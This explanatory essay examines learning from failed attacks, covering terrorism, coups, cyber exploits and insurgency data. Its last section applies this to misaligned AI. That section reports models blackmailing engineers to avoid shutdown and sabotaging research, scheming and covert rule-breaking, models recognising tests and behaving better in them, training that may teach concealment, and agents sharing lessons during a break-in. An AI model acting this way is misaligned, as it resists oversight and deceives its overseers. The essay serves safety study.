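In START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement*, Dahl says that even great analysis won't convince decision-makers to act without "some darn solid evidence". Before September 2001, a warning that terrorists might use hijacked airliners as bombs did not convince officials at the Federal Aviation Administration. A failed attack can supply the missing evidence, because a real bomb is much harder to dismiss than an analyst's theory. But it can also keep attention on one kind of attacker for too long. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*,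 Dahl criticizes the department for responding slowly as the threat changed and for paying too little attention to domestic terrorism.

### Metal detectors

On 10 November 1972 three men hijacked a Southern Airways flight and threatened to crash it into a nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, unless they got $10 million. They ended up in Havana, and nobody died. Americans had become used to hijackings by then, and the airlines had resisted screening everyone, but it was hard to see this near miss as a sign that existing defences worked. From January 1973 the government required airlines to screen all passengers and their hand luggage.

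Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested what such measures achieved. They analyzed quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack together, from 1968 to 1988, to see whether one kind increased as another declined. Hijackings fell after metal detectors were introduced, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Fortifying American embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations of people outside them.

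The researchers couldn't observe the attackers' reasoning, so they inferred substitution from the timing. The fall in hijackings is also hard to attribute to metal detectors alone, because at about the same time, in February 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which took away a favorite refuge.

A defense can still be useful when attackers respond by switching to other methods or targets. If screening prevents ten hijackings and causes four extra kidnappings, the defender still gains unless a kidnapping does more than 2.5 times the harm of a hijacking. But an assassination may well be that much worse than a failed attack on an embassy wall, so defenders have reason to consider where attackers will go next before closing a gap.

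Metal detectors show that defenders can respond effectively to attacks, but are weak evidence that defenders learn from failed ones. Most hijackers before 1973 took control of an aircraft, and many reached their chosen destination. It took years of hijackings and an exceptionally frightening near miss to overcome objections to screening.

### Purges after failed coups

Rulers often respond to a failed coup much faster. *Leader Survival and Purges after a Failed Coup d'État* (Easton and Siverson, 2018) found that leaders who purged their rivals after surviving a coup tended to stay in power longer than those who did not.

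A failed coup shows a ruler which officers are disloyal, which is otherwise very hard to learn. Officers who dislike the ruler normally have good reason to hide it, but during a coup they have to choose a side. The ruler can then remove those who sided with the coup, which lowers both s (the chance that the attacker can try again) and D. The Weimar state missed this opportunity by leaving judges and officials who sympathized with the plotters in their posts.

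The comparison may exaggerate how much purges help. A ruler needs loyal forces to arrest generals, and a ruler who has them would probably have outlasted weaker rulers even without a purge. Weak rulers may leave their rivals alone because they fear provoking a second coup.

Purges also tend to reach people who had nothing to do with the coup. After part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016, his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including teachers and judges. Nobody has tried another coup there since, but most of those dismissed could not have taken part in the first one. A government that is removing its critics can easily claim to be learning from a failed coup.

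### What an attempt costs the attacker

A failed attack can show defenders a method that would have worked later. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyzes this problem for hackers who have a secret way into someone's computers, such as a software flaw unknown to its maker. The hackers can use it now or save it for something more important, but someone may fix the flaw while they wait.

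The method's *stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and its *persistence*, P, is the same chance if the attacker does not. (This S is different from the s in the earlier formula.) The gap between P and S measures how much using the method helps the defender block it.

The stakes change from year to year, and the attacker knows only this year's. The best policy is to pick a threshold, T, and use the method whenever the stakes are at least that high. Let u be the chance that they are in a given year, G the average gain when they are, and w the value today of one unit of gain a year from now. The method's long-term value, V, is then:

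V = u(G + wSV) + (1 − u)wPV

The first part covers years in which the attacker uses the method, gains G and keeps the method with probability S. The second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives:

V = uG ÷ [(1 − wP) + uw(P − S)]

If a die roll sets the stakes each year, and P is 0.8, S is 0.1 and w is 0.9, the best threshold is 3. The attacker then uses the method on four of the six possible rolls, for an average gain of 4.5, so uG is 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.42, or 0.7, and V is about 4.3.

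Using the method this year lowers the chance of having it next year from 0.8 to 0.1. The attacker therefore loses w(P − S)V, which is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.3, or about 2.7. If the stakes are only 2, the attacker loses more than it gains even if the attack works perfectly. If the stakes are 4 but a rushed attempt has only a 50% chance of working, the expected gain is also 2, and the attacker should wait. If an attempt fails and exposes the method, the attacker loses 2.7 and ends up worse off unless it learns something worth at least that much.

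If using the method never gives it away, S is also 0.8. The attacker then loses nothing by trying and should use the method every year, and V rises to 12.5. By noticing attacks and fixing the flaw, the defender in the first example removes about two thirds of that value and makes the attacker hold back when the stakes are low.

An attacker's restraint can mislead the defender. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their own weaknesses by the attacks they see when little is at stake, because a capable attacker may be saving the best methods for a crisis.

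Defenders can also learn from an attack that succeeds. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare-earth materials, stopped selling them to Japan, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines elsewhere, which they had not done while Chinese supplies were cheap and reliable. China apparently should have waited to use this pressure.

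The model suits states with a few valuable secrets better than it suits most terrorists. Axelrod and Iliev note that a group bent on causing harm may see the stakes as roughly constant. In that case no better occasion will come, so the group should use its method as soon as possible and for as long as possible. The model also leaves out the benefit of practice, which gives attackers who improve with each attempt another reason to attack early.

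### Four conditions for learning

Defenders learn from a failed attack if they notice it, find out who was behind it, understand why it failed and decide that preventing the next one is worth the money. If each of these four steps happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would happen only 41% of the time.

Attacks are hardest to notice when they leave no visible damage. Axelrod and Iliev cite an estimate that attacks using unknown software flaws last 312 days on average before anyone discovers them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, went undetected for 17 months. Physical attacks are usually more obvious, but no one in Washington noticed for most of a year that a boat meant to attack USS The Sullivans had sunk.

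Attribution matters more for some responses than for others. A metal detector works on anyone who carries a gun, so airports could lower D without knowing who the next hijacker would be, but arrests and purges require names. *Countering Terrorism* notes that the attackers often remain unknown and that groups sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out. A defender who can't identify the attackers can still close the gap, but the attackers remain free to look for another one.

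Defenders can fail to understand an attack even if they have recovered the bomb and caught the bomber. They need to know whether the guards, the passengers or a bad detonator stopped the attack, because only some of these will help next time. They also have to ask what the attacker would do differently.

Defenders who discover an attack may still not fix the flaw it used. According to Axelrod and Iliev, Chinese hackers often got caught spying on American companies but could continue because many of their targets had not installed the available patches. In one study they cite, about 30% of publicly known software flaws still had no patch a month after disclosure.

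Officials are sometimes right to stop paying for a security measure. Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 0.5%. It prevents an average loss of $15 million a year, so it is worth having. After a few quiet years, officials may come to believe that the chance is only 1% without the measure and 0.25% with it. They then estimate that it saves $7.5 million a year, less than it costs, and cancel it. If the threat hasn't changed, they have forgotten what they learned from the failed attack. But if half of the attackers have moved to other targets and do just as much harm there, the new estimate is correct, and the officials are right to spend the money on something else.

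## What do large datasets show about attackers after a failure?

People remember al-Qaeda and the Nazi Party partly because they went on to succeed. A database of attacks also includes groups that almost nobody remembers, so it should give a fairer picture of what usually follows a failure. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) used such a database in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* to study why some people succeed after repeated failures and others never do. They compared American scientists applying for research grants, start-up founders and terrorist groups.

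Their terrorism data come from the Global Terrorism Database and cover 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organizations between 1970 and 2017. They counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person and as a failure otherwise. They compared failures by the number of people wounded.

This is a crude definition of failure. The Munich putsch would count as a success because it killed four policemen and a bystander. A group that telephoned a warning and then blew up an empty office, as planned, would count as having failed. In a preprint of the same study, *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), the researchers defend the definition by noting that 84.7% of the attacks were assassinations, assaults or bombings, which they treat as aimed at people, though many bombs are aimed at buildings.

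### How the k model works

Yin and colleagues explain the difference between those who improve and those who don't with a simple model. Every attempt has many parts. In a grant application these include the budget and the data plan, and in a bombing they might be the detonator, the route and the timing. Each part has a score between 0 and 1. Before a new attempt, the group goes through the parts one by one:

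1. It looks back at its last k attempts and picks out the best version of the part, with score x*.
2. With probability p = (1 − x*)^α, it makes a new version. This takes one unit of time, and the new score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Otherwise it reuses the best version, which takes no time.

The number α determines how likely a group is to keep a good part. The researchers set it to 0.6 in their simulations. At that value, a group has about a 25% chance of replacing a part that scores 0.9, even though the new version has a 90% chance of being worse.

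If k is 1, the group remembers only its last attempt, so it loses the good version as soon as it tries a worse one, which has about a 23% chance of happening each time. If k is 2, the group can still go back after one worse attempt. It loses the good version only if it makes two worse attempts in a row, and the chance of that is about 5%.

This difference produces a threshold. Let z be the amount by which a version falls short of a perfect score. The group replaces that version with probability z^α and forgets it only after k replacements in a row, so the version survives for roughly 1 ÷ z^(kα) attempts. Averaged over all values of z, this comes to 1 ÷ (1 − kα) if kα is below 1. With α at 0.6 and k at 1, the average is 2.5 attempts. Once kα reaches 1, the average is infinite, because a few nearly perfect versions last almost indefinitely and the group can build on them.

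The threshold, k*, is therefore 1 ÷ α, or 1.67 in this case. A group that draws on one past attempt stagnates, while a group that draws on two keeps improving and also gets faster, because it has fewer parts to replace. In the long run, the time needed to prepare the nth attempt shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ), where γ is the learning rate. The percentages below are approximate because they apply that formula from the first attempt onwards.

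| Past attempts the group draws on (k) | Learning rate (γ) | Preparation time for the 16th attempt, compared with the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | No lasting improvement |
| 2 | 0.167 | About 63% |
| 3 or more | 0.375 | About 35% |

Remembering more than three attempts doesn't raise the learning rate. Beyond that point, a good version is more likely to be replaced by a better one than to be forgotten. Two equally talented groups can therefore have very different outcomes because one remembers one more failure than the other. The stagnating group works harder, but spends much of its effort changing things that were already good.

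In this model k reflects both what a group remembers and whether its old tactics still work. Yin and colleagues point out that old tactics lose value when they attract publicity and tighter security. This suggests that if the police changed their methods after every attack, a tactic from three attempts ago might be useless even to a group that remembered it perfectly, and the group could fall below the threshold. Like the arrest of an expert, such changes would lower A, the factor for the attacker's learning.

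### What the terrorism data show

The model predicts that groups that eventually succeed start out much like those that don't, but later diverge from them. The researchers counted a run of failures as unsuccessful if the group killed nobody and then made no attack for at least five years. Their analysis of timing includes 446 runs of failures that ended in a fatal attack and 321 that did not.

The table gives their main results for terrorism. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

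| Comparison | Result | P value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of failures, successful and unsuccessful runs | About the same | 0.995 |
| People wounded in the first failure | No clear difference | 0.289 |
| People wounded in the second failure | More in the successful runs | 0.033 |
| Change in the number wounded from first to second failure, successful runs | An increase | 0.026 |
| The same change, unsuccessful runs | No increase | 0.901 |
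| Change from the first gap between failures to the second | Gaps shrink more in the successful runs | 0.094 |

In the runs of attacks that eventually killed someone, the number wounded rose between the first failure and the last one before success (P = 0.027). Pure luck does not explain this well, because if the groups had learned nothing, their later failures should have wounded no more people than the first. The groups that succeeded also had not simply tried more often.

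But only a small part of this large dataset covers repeated failures by the same group. The comparisons of people wounded use about 230 successful runs and 170 unsuccessful ones. With a sample that size, the P value of 0.289 for the first attack means that the researchers did not find a difference, but there could still be one. The evidence for an increase from first to second failure comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.051.

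The early difference in timing was weaker for terrorists than for the scientists (P = 0.0003) or the entrepreneurs (P = 0.007). All three main results for terrorism also weakened between the preprint and the article published in *Nature*. The P value for timing, for example, rose from 0.0499 to 0.094. *Nature* has since attached a notice of amendments to the article, so the corrected version is the better source for exact figures.

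Some of the results also depend on how the researchers define inactivity and which attacks they include. The P value for the number wounded in the second failure rises from 0.033 to about 0.08 if a group counts as inactive after three or seven years instead of five. It falls to 0.007 if they include only types of attack aimed at people. The pattern is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the total of 170,350 attacks suggests.

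The learning rate is harder to estimate. Few groups failed many times, so the preprint uses at most four gaps per run. Its estimate of γ for the successful groups is 0.67, or 0.41 when each group is allowed its own starting speed. If these groups were learning at the model's full rate, the first estimate implies that α is about 2 and the threshold is 0.5, so even a group that drew on a single past attempt would improve. The second implies a threshold of about 1.4, so the same group would stagnate. Nobody knows, therefore, how many failures a terrorist group has to remember, and the 1.67 in the worked example was not measured from terrorist groups.

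Policing could also explain the whole pattern, with learning playing little part. Groups that the police are pursuing would lose members, take longer to prepare, hurt fewer people and then disappear, and the database would list them as unsuccessful. Groups that the police had missed would carry on and eventually kill someone. The two sets would diverge early, as the model predicts, even if they learned equally well from their failures. Yin and colleagues did not have data on arrests, so they could not separate the two explanations.

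### The Red Queen's lead

An older study looked at how quickly insurgents killed soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, went through the deaths of coalition soldiers province by province. They called any day on which insurgents killed at least one soldier a fatal day. The gaps between fatal days roughly followed a progress curve, a formula that engineers use to describe how factories speed up with practice:

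nth gap = first gap × n^(−b)

The number b determines how fast the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days, the later ones are:

| Gap | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| 4th | 200 days | 100 days | 50 days | 25 days |
| 16th | 400 days | 100 days | 25 days | 6 days |

Johnson and colleagues call the insurgents the Red Queen and the coalition's forces the Blue King. The first name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Both sides keep adapting, and R is the insurgents' lead. The bigger their lead, the more often they kill, so the time between fatal days is proportional to 1 ÷ R.

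If the army never adapts, the insurgents gain one step with every fatal day. R grows in proportion to n, the gaps shrink in proportion to 1 ÷ n, and b is 1. If the army cancels every gain at once, R and b stay close to zero. For the cases in between, the researchers model the contest as a series of coin tosses, where heads adds one to R and tails subtracts one. After n tosses, R is typically about √n away from zero, so b is 0.5. In the real provinces, b varied widely around 0.5.

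So b depends on both sides, and behaves more like A × D than like A alone. A high value could come from quick insurgents or a slow army. This makes b useful for studying who learns more, but it doesn't measure how much either side learned.

The coin also shows why a b of 0.5 is poor evidence that attackers out-learn defenders. A fair coin favours neither side, so the army is mostly ahead in about half of all sequences of tosses. In those provinces soldiers rarely die, so there are too few fatal days to draw a curve. Johnson and colleagues use this to explain why about half the provinces, including nine of Iraq's eighteen, are missing from their results. The escalation in the remaining provinces is therefore what one would expect if the two sides were evenly matched and the researchers could plot only the half where the insurgents had pulled ahead.

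The first gap between fatal days seemed to predict the later gaps. Across the Afghan provinces, b was close to 0.91 × log₁₀(first gap) − 1.25, so a first gap of 100 days gives a b of 0.57. Using only a province's first gap and a line fitted to the other provinces, the researchers estimated the dates of fatal days years ahead. Even their worst estimates had the right order of magnitude.

According to the formula, a province whose first gap was 100 days and one whose first gap was 300 days should both have a 13th gap of about 23 days. Chance would produce a similar convergence, although this one could reflect a law of insurgency. If a province's first gap happens to be unusually long, the later gaps will probably be shorter whether or not anybody learns anything, and the longer the first gap was, the steeper the fall will look.

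Chance alone would not make the gaps shrink in most provinces, but more soldiers might, because they give the insurgents more targets. Johnson and colleagues doubt that troop increases were responsible. Insurgents killed their first soldier in Paktia province in March 2002 and in Wardak in July 2007, so a single national increase could hardly have produced the same pattern in both. Separate increases could explain it, since commanders sent troops into different provinces at different times, but the researchers argue that those deployments would have had to follow a very contrived pattern. Their argument is plausible, but they did not have troop numbers for each province to test it.

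The study also found signs that the defenders were catching up. In Afghanistan, the later fatal days tended to fall after the dates the formula predicted, which the researchers take as evidence that the military was getting better at disrupting attacks. In Iraq, the gaps between fatal days began to lengthen around the time the United States sent extra troops. The researchers left this later period out of their main comparison, so the curves describe the years when the insurgents were doing well.

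Finally, the curve counts only the insurgents' successes, meaning attacks that killed soldiers. The researchers excluded other attacks because they happened almost every day and would have made every gap about one day long. The data therefore omit failures such as a roadside bomb that didn't go off, even though an insurgent group may have learned a great deal from it. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) later published a version in *Science* that added terrorist groups around the world, again using fatal attacks.

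Readers have sometimes treated the curve as a direct measure of skill. The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, summarized the argument as attacks coming faster "as insurgents become more proficient at their craft". Brian Tivnan, one of the researchers, was more careful. "We stop short of identifying what the causes and effects are," he said in Live Science's *Deadly Dance Between Taliban and U.S. Forces Mirrors Predator and Prey Evolution*.

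### More attacks or deadlier attacks?

Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, found that groups attack more often as they gain experience, but that the typical attack does not become deadlier. Experienced groups kill more people because they attack more often.

Their explanation is growth. Attacks attract recruits, and a larger group can carry out more attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell of ten people needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and that each attack brings in enough recruits for one more cell. With two cells the group attacks every 50 days on average, and with ten cells every 10 days. The gaps shrink in proportion to 1 ÷ n, so b is 1. On a progress curve, this group would look like a very fast learner, even though each cell still takes 100 days and is no better at its work than the first cell was.

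In their preprint, Yin and colleagues object that this model allows only one rate of shrinkage, whereas they measured slower ones, and that neither it nor the Red Queen model explains why some groups improve and others don't. Both objections are fair, but growth could still be part of the explanation. A group that gains more recruits after some attacks than after others, or loses some of them to the police, would speed up more slowly than the simplest version of the model predicts.

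The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether attacks become more severe with experience. Yin and colleagues counted the wounded in attacks that killed nobody, and stopped at the first death. Clauset and Gleditsch looked at deaths over a group's whole career. Perhaps groups learn the basics early, such as how to make a bomb that hurts anyone, and then stop improving. This would fit Kenney's view that militants learn, but not particularly well. It would also mean that groups learn the most from failure at the beginning, when they have the most to learn.

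Growth can make a group much more dangerous even if its members learn nothing, because each extra attempt is another chance to succeed by luck, as with Aum Shinrikyo's ten chemical attacks. The formula s × A × D leaves this out because it covers only the next attempt. A defender who sees attacks speeding up may also mistake the cause and spend money on countering a new technique when the attackers' real advantage is recruitment.

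### What the databases leave out

A group leaves the data when it stops attacking, and this can distort averages. Suppose half the groups attack every 50 days, the other half attack every 150 days, and none of them ever changes. The average gap is 100 days. If the police break up all the slow groups, the average falls to 50 days, although no group has become faster. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each group with its own past. When Yin and colleagues did so, the preprint's estimate of γ fell from 0.67 to 0.41, which suggests that part of the apparent speedup came from how they had combined the groups.

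A group can also stop attacking without giving up. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that people who fail may change their goals and move into activities that the data do not cover. A group that turned from bombing to elections and then won power would count as a failure in their data. Groups also split and change their names, so a splinter group may start with no recorded attacks but twenty years of inherited experience, as the Real IRA did.

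Foiled plots are a larger gap. The Global Terrorism Database counts attackers who at least set out to attack, but omits plots that police stopped at the planning stage. That excludes a large share of the American jihadist plots described by START, which also runs the database. If police foil a group's third and fourth plots, the data show only a long interval between its second attack and its fifth attempt. If the group then learns to hide its plans, but not to make better bombs, its attacks appear to come faster even though it is plotting no more often than before.

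Attacks with no known perpetrator cause a similar problem, because researchers can't add them to any group's history. Yin and colleagues also dropped records that rested on speculation or doubtful claims of responsibility. This was sensible, but groups have more reason to claim a bombing that made the news than one that failed, so the missing cases probably include many failures.

These databases record what attackers did but almost nothing about what defenders changed in response. They can't show whether a group stopped because it was discouraged, because the police arrested its bomb-maker or because guards closed the security gap it had used. Even perfect records of attacks would show only the combined effect of what both sides learned.

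Because chance partly determines whether a detonator works, a better test would compare groups whose first bomb failed to explode with similar groups whose first bomb went off. If attackers learn more from failure than from success, the groups whose first bomb failed should do better the second time. Bad bomb-makers produce more duds, so researchers would have to match groups by training and type of device. They would also need the defenders' files, because a bomb that explodes usually provokes a much bigger response than one that doesn't.

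## Could a misaligned AI learn from being caught?

The groups in these databases consist of people, who remember their failures or can ask someone who does. An AI system may remember nothing. A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training sets and ordinary use leaves unchanged. A developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once, and each run starts with the same weights and whatever text someone gives it. If one run attempts something harmful and the developer stops it, the next run starts where the first one did. The young offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia thought arrest was more likely after they had been arrested, but a run that has ended can't learn from being stopped.

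In RAND's terms, a single run can acquire and interpret knowledge but has no built-in way to distribute or store it. A lesson can reach other runs if the developer retrains the model on the run, if runs leave notes for later ones, if they exchange messages while working, or if accounts of the incident end up in the text used to train the next model. The learner differs in each case, and in the last one it may be a model from another company.

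It may be wrong to treat a model as a single learner. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes a proposal that a model learns many personas, or characters, during its first stage of training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, a developer who corrects the assistant may leave the other characters unchanged. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues offer some support for this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in a story in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

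### Retraining on the behaviour

Developers who catch a model misbehaving can collect examples of good behaviour in similar situations and adjust the model's weights to make such responses more likely. They can also use reinforcement learning, which means letting the model act, scoring the results and adjusting the weights towards whatever scored well. Neither method requires the model to remember the incident. Police who catch a bomber can lock him up, but they have no comparable way to change his habits.

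Kutasov and colleagues describe Anthropic's attempts to correct a fault revealed in 2025. In fictional dilemmas, its models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the AI also gave ethical reasons for its choice lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%.

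The most efficient training set replaced these dilemmas with conversations in which a user faced an ethical problem and the AI gave advice. It also brought the rate down to about 1%, with roughly a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of dilemmas. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model.

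The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not on audits that the training had not targeted. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the developer loses a way of detecting a problem that is still there. Anthropic had used such near-copies to train the publicly released Claude Sonnet 4.5. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

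A different method carried over better to new situations. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes joint work with OpenAI, which trained its o3 and o4-mini models to cite and apply written rules against covert actions such as secretly breaking instructions. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Further training on skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate only to 0.8%.

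Retraining that works mainly lowers s, here the chance that the system makes another attempt. An arrest also lowers s, but a developer can keep using a retrained system. It is hard to know whether the retraining worked. Apollo Research points out that training against scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals, could either remove it or teach a model to hide it better, and that both outcomes look the same on the surface. In some experiments, training against detected misbehaviour has led models to conceal it.

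### Selection without a learner

Hidden tendencies can also come to make up most of those that remain, even if the model doesn't learn to hide anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 harmful tendencies, and tests reveal 80 and miss 20. Each round of training removes 90% of the visible tendencies, because the developer targets them, and 10% of the hidden ones, because some of the training's effect carries over to them.

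| | Visible tendencies | Hidden tendencies | Total | Hidden share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 26 | 69% |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 | 95% |

The first round cuts the total from 100 tendencies to 26, so by this count the model is much safer. But the hidden share has risen from 20% to 69%. Someone who examined only the remaining 26 might conclude that the model had learned to hide its misbehaviour, although all 18 hidden tendencies were there from the start. Similarly, when police arrest the careless members of a group, the careful ones remain.

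The tests also exaggerate the improvement. After two rounds, the harmful tendencies they detect fall by 99%, from 80 to 0.8, but the total falls by 83%. If the developer would have stopped the visible misbehaviour before it did any harm, only the hidden tendencies matter, and those fall only from 20 to 16.2. Good test results may also lead the developer to give the model more work. After one round, the model has 26 harmful tendencies instead of 100, but with four times as many occasions to act on them, it is slightly more dangerous than before. The same complacency can push D above 1 after a failed attack.

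The 10% figure is the one better training can change. If the first round also removed 60% of the hidden tendencies, 8 of them would remain and the total would be 16. Training on conversations about users' dilemmas seems to have had this kind of advantage over training on near-copies of the test.

In this example, a tendency is "hidden" only in the sense that the tests don't reach it. This fits Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in situations close to its training and worse in those further away. A year after the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in advanced models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Earlier training may have missed these tendencies, but the models had changed and the researchers studied new situations, so the failures are weak evidence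 for selection.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (2025) explains the theory behind the effect, arguing that we should expect an AI to have patterns of thought that make it behave in ways that lead training to preserve them. If two models refuse to blackmail anyone in training, one because it is averse to blackmail and the other because refusing gets a high score, training rewards them equally. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in use, depending on their motives. It acknowledges that the theory leaves out how an AI's motives might change through reflection, which is closer to how a human plotter learns.

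There are some signs that training favours the second kind of model. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that visible misbehaviour was declining in the most advanced models, but that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models increased reward-seeking, a tendency to do whatever the model thinks its grader will reward. Such a model would behave well where it expected to be graded and less predictably elsewhere.

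Apollo Research and OpenAI also trained o4-mini to have the secret goal of sabotaging its successor, and then gave it the training against covert actions. This largely suppressed the goal, but when the researchers probed further, they still found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue it. They had not made the model resist the training, so correcting it was probably easier than correcting a model that did resist.

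### Tests that a model recognizes

A test can also miss misbehaviour because the model recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated. In one experimental OpenAI training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, the rate rose from 2.0% early in the run to 20.6% late in it.

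The run included no safety training or training against scheming, so this increase was not a response to being caught. The model may simply have become better at working out its situation, which is useful for many tasks. The increases after the training against covert actions were smaller, from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3.

Evaluation awareness, whatever its origin, still matters to developers trying to learn from a failure. Apollo Research established that mentioning a test in its reasoning made o3 less likely to take covert actions. Part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from the model recognizing more of the tests.

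If a model always behaves well in tests it recognizes, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be lower than the rate in tests it doesn't recognize, and the gap grows with the share it recognizes. Suppose the developer sees misbehaviour in 1% of all tests. If the model recognizes 20.6% of them, it misbehaves in about 1.3% of the rest (1 ÷ 0.794). If it recognizes 95%, it misbehaves in 20% of the rest. The developer could not tell these two cases apart from the 1% figure alone.

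The real share may be higher than the count, because a model could recognize a test without writing that it had. But Apollo Research found that 2025 models often guessed a test's purpose wrong, and sometimes misbehaved even when they guessed right. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal workings appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

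### Notes and messages between runs

Some AI systems can save notes for later runs. A coding assistant, for example, may keep a file about a project so that the next run doesn't repeat a mistake. The same file could record that a particular action led somebody to stop the previous run. Later runs would read the file and behave differently even though the weights hadn't changed, so the system as a whole would have learned in much the way an armed group does.

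An AI system's saved notes are less durable than a militant's memory. The developer can read, correct or delete the file, and deletion removes the lesson unless there is another copy. By contrast, police who seize a terrorist manual can't erase what its readers have already practised. There is little direct evidence that an AI system has used saved notes to do better after a developer stopped it, so the case that this happens currently rests mostly on how the systems work.

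Messages allow runs to learn from each other's failures. Suppose 100 runs each try a different way of cheating on a task, and each way has a 1% chance of working. If the runs can't communicate, one succeeds on average. If they can, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one finds a working method, which all the others can then copy.

The clearest example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents shared lessons on a message board during the break-in, and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. An IRA member who tested a new bomb could die, whereas a run that takes a risk for the group risks only failing its own task. So s can be close to zero for each run and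 close to 1 for the group.

Sharing also carries a risk that Patrizio Peci's Red Brigades knew. The developer can find any message that helps another run, if somebody thinks to look in the right place.

### Accounts of incidents in training data

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, mostly from the internet. The collection includes research papers, news stories and fiction about AI, so a later model can be trained on accounts of an earlier model's misbehaviour. It could learn facts from them, such as what a particular test looks like, and also a more general expectation about how AI systems behave.

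Researchers already take precautions against models learning facts about tests and monitoring from their training data. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models pretrained before the blackmail tests were published, so the models could not have read about them. A developer that publishes a test may therefore need a new one for its next model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) suggests that for the same reason it may be worth removing some text from training data, including detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

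Alex Turner's 2025 essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* raised the concern that models that repeatedly read about AI systems deceiving people and seizing power may act the same way when told they are an AI. Turner called for experiments, and Tice and colleagues carried out the first controlled one.

The researchers trained four small models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary text. Another got ordinary text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice between a good action and a harmful one.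 The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, and adding good examples helped much more. Adding bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to other scenarios. A model choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, so even the worst-scoring model had no clear overall preference for harm. Perhaps the internet already contains so many stories of rogue AI that another 1% makes little difference.

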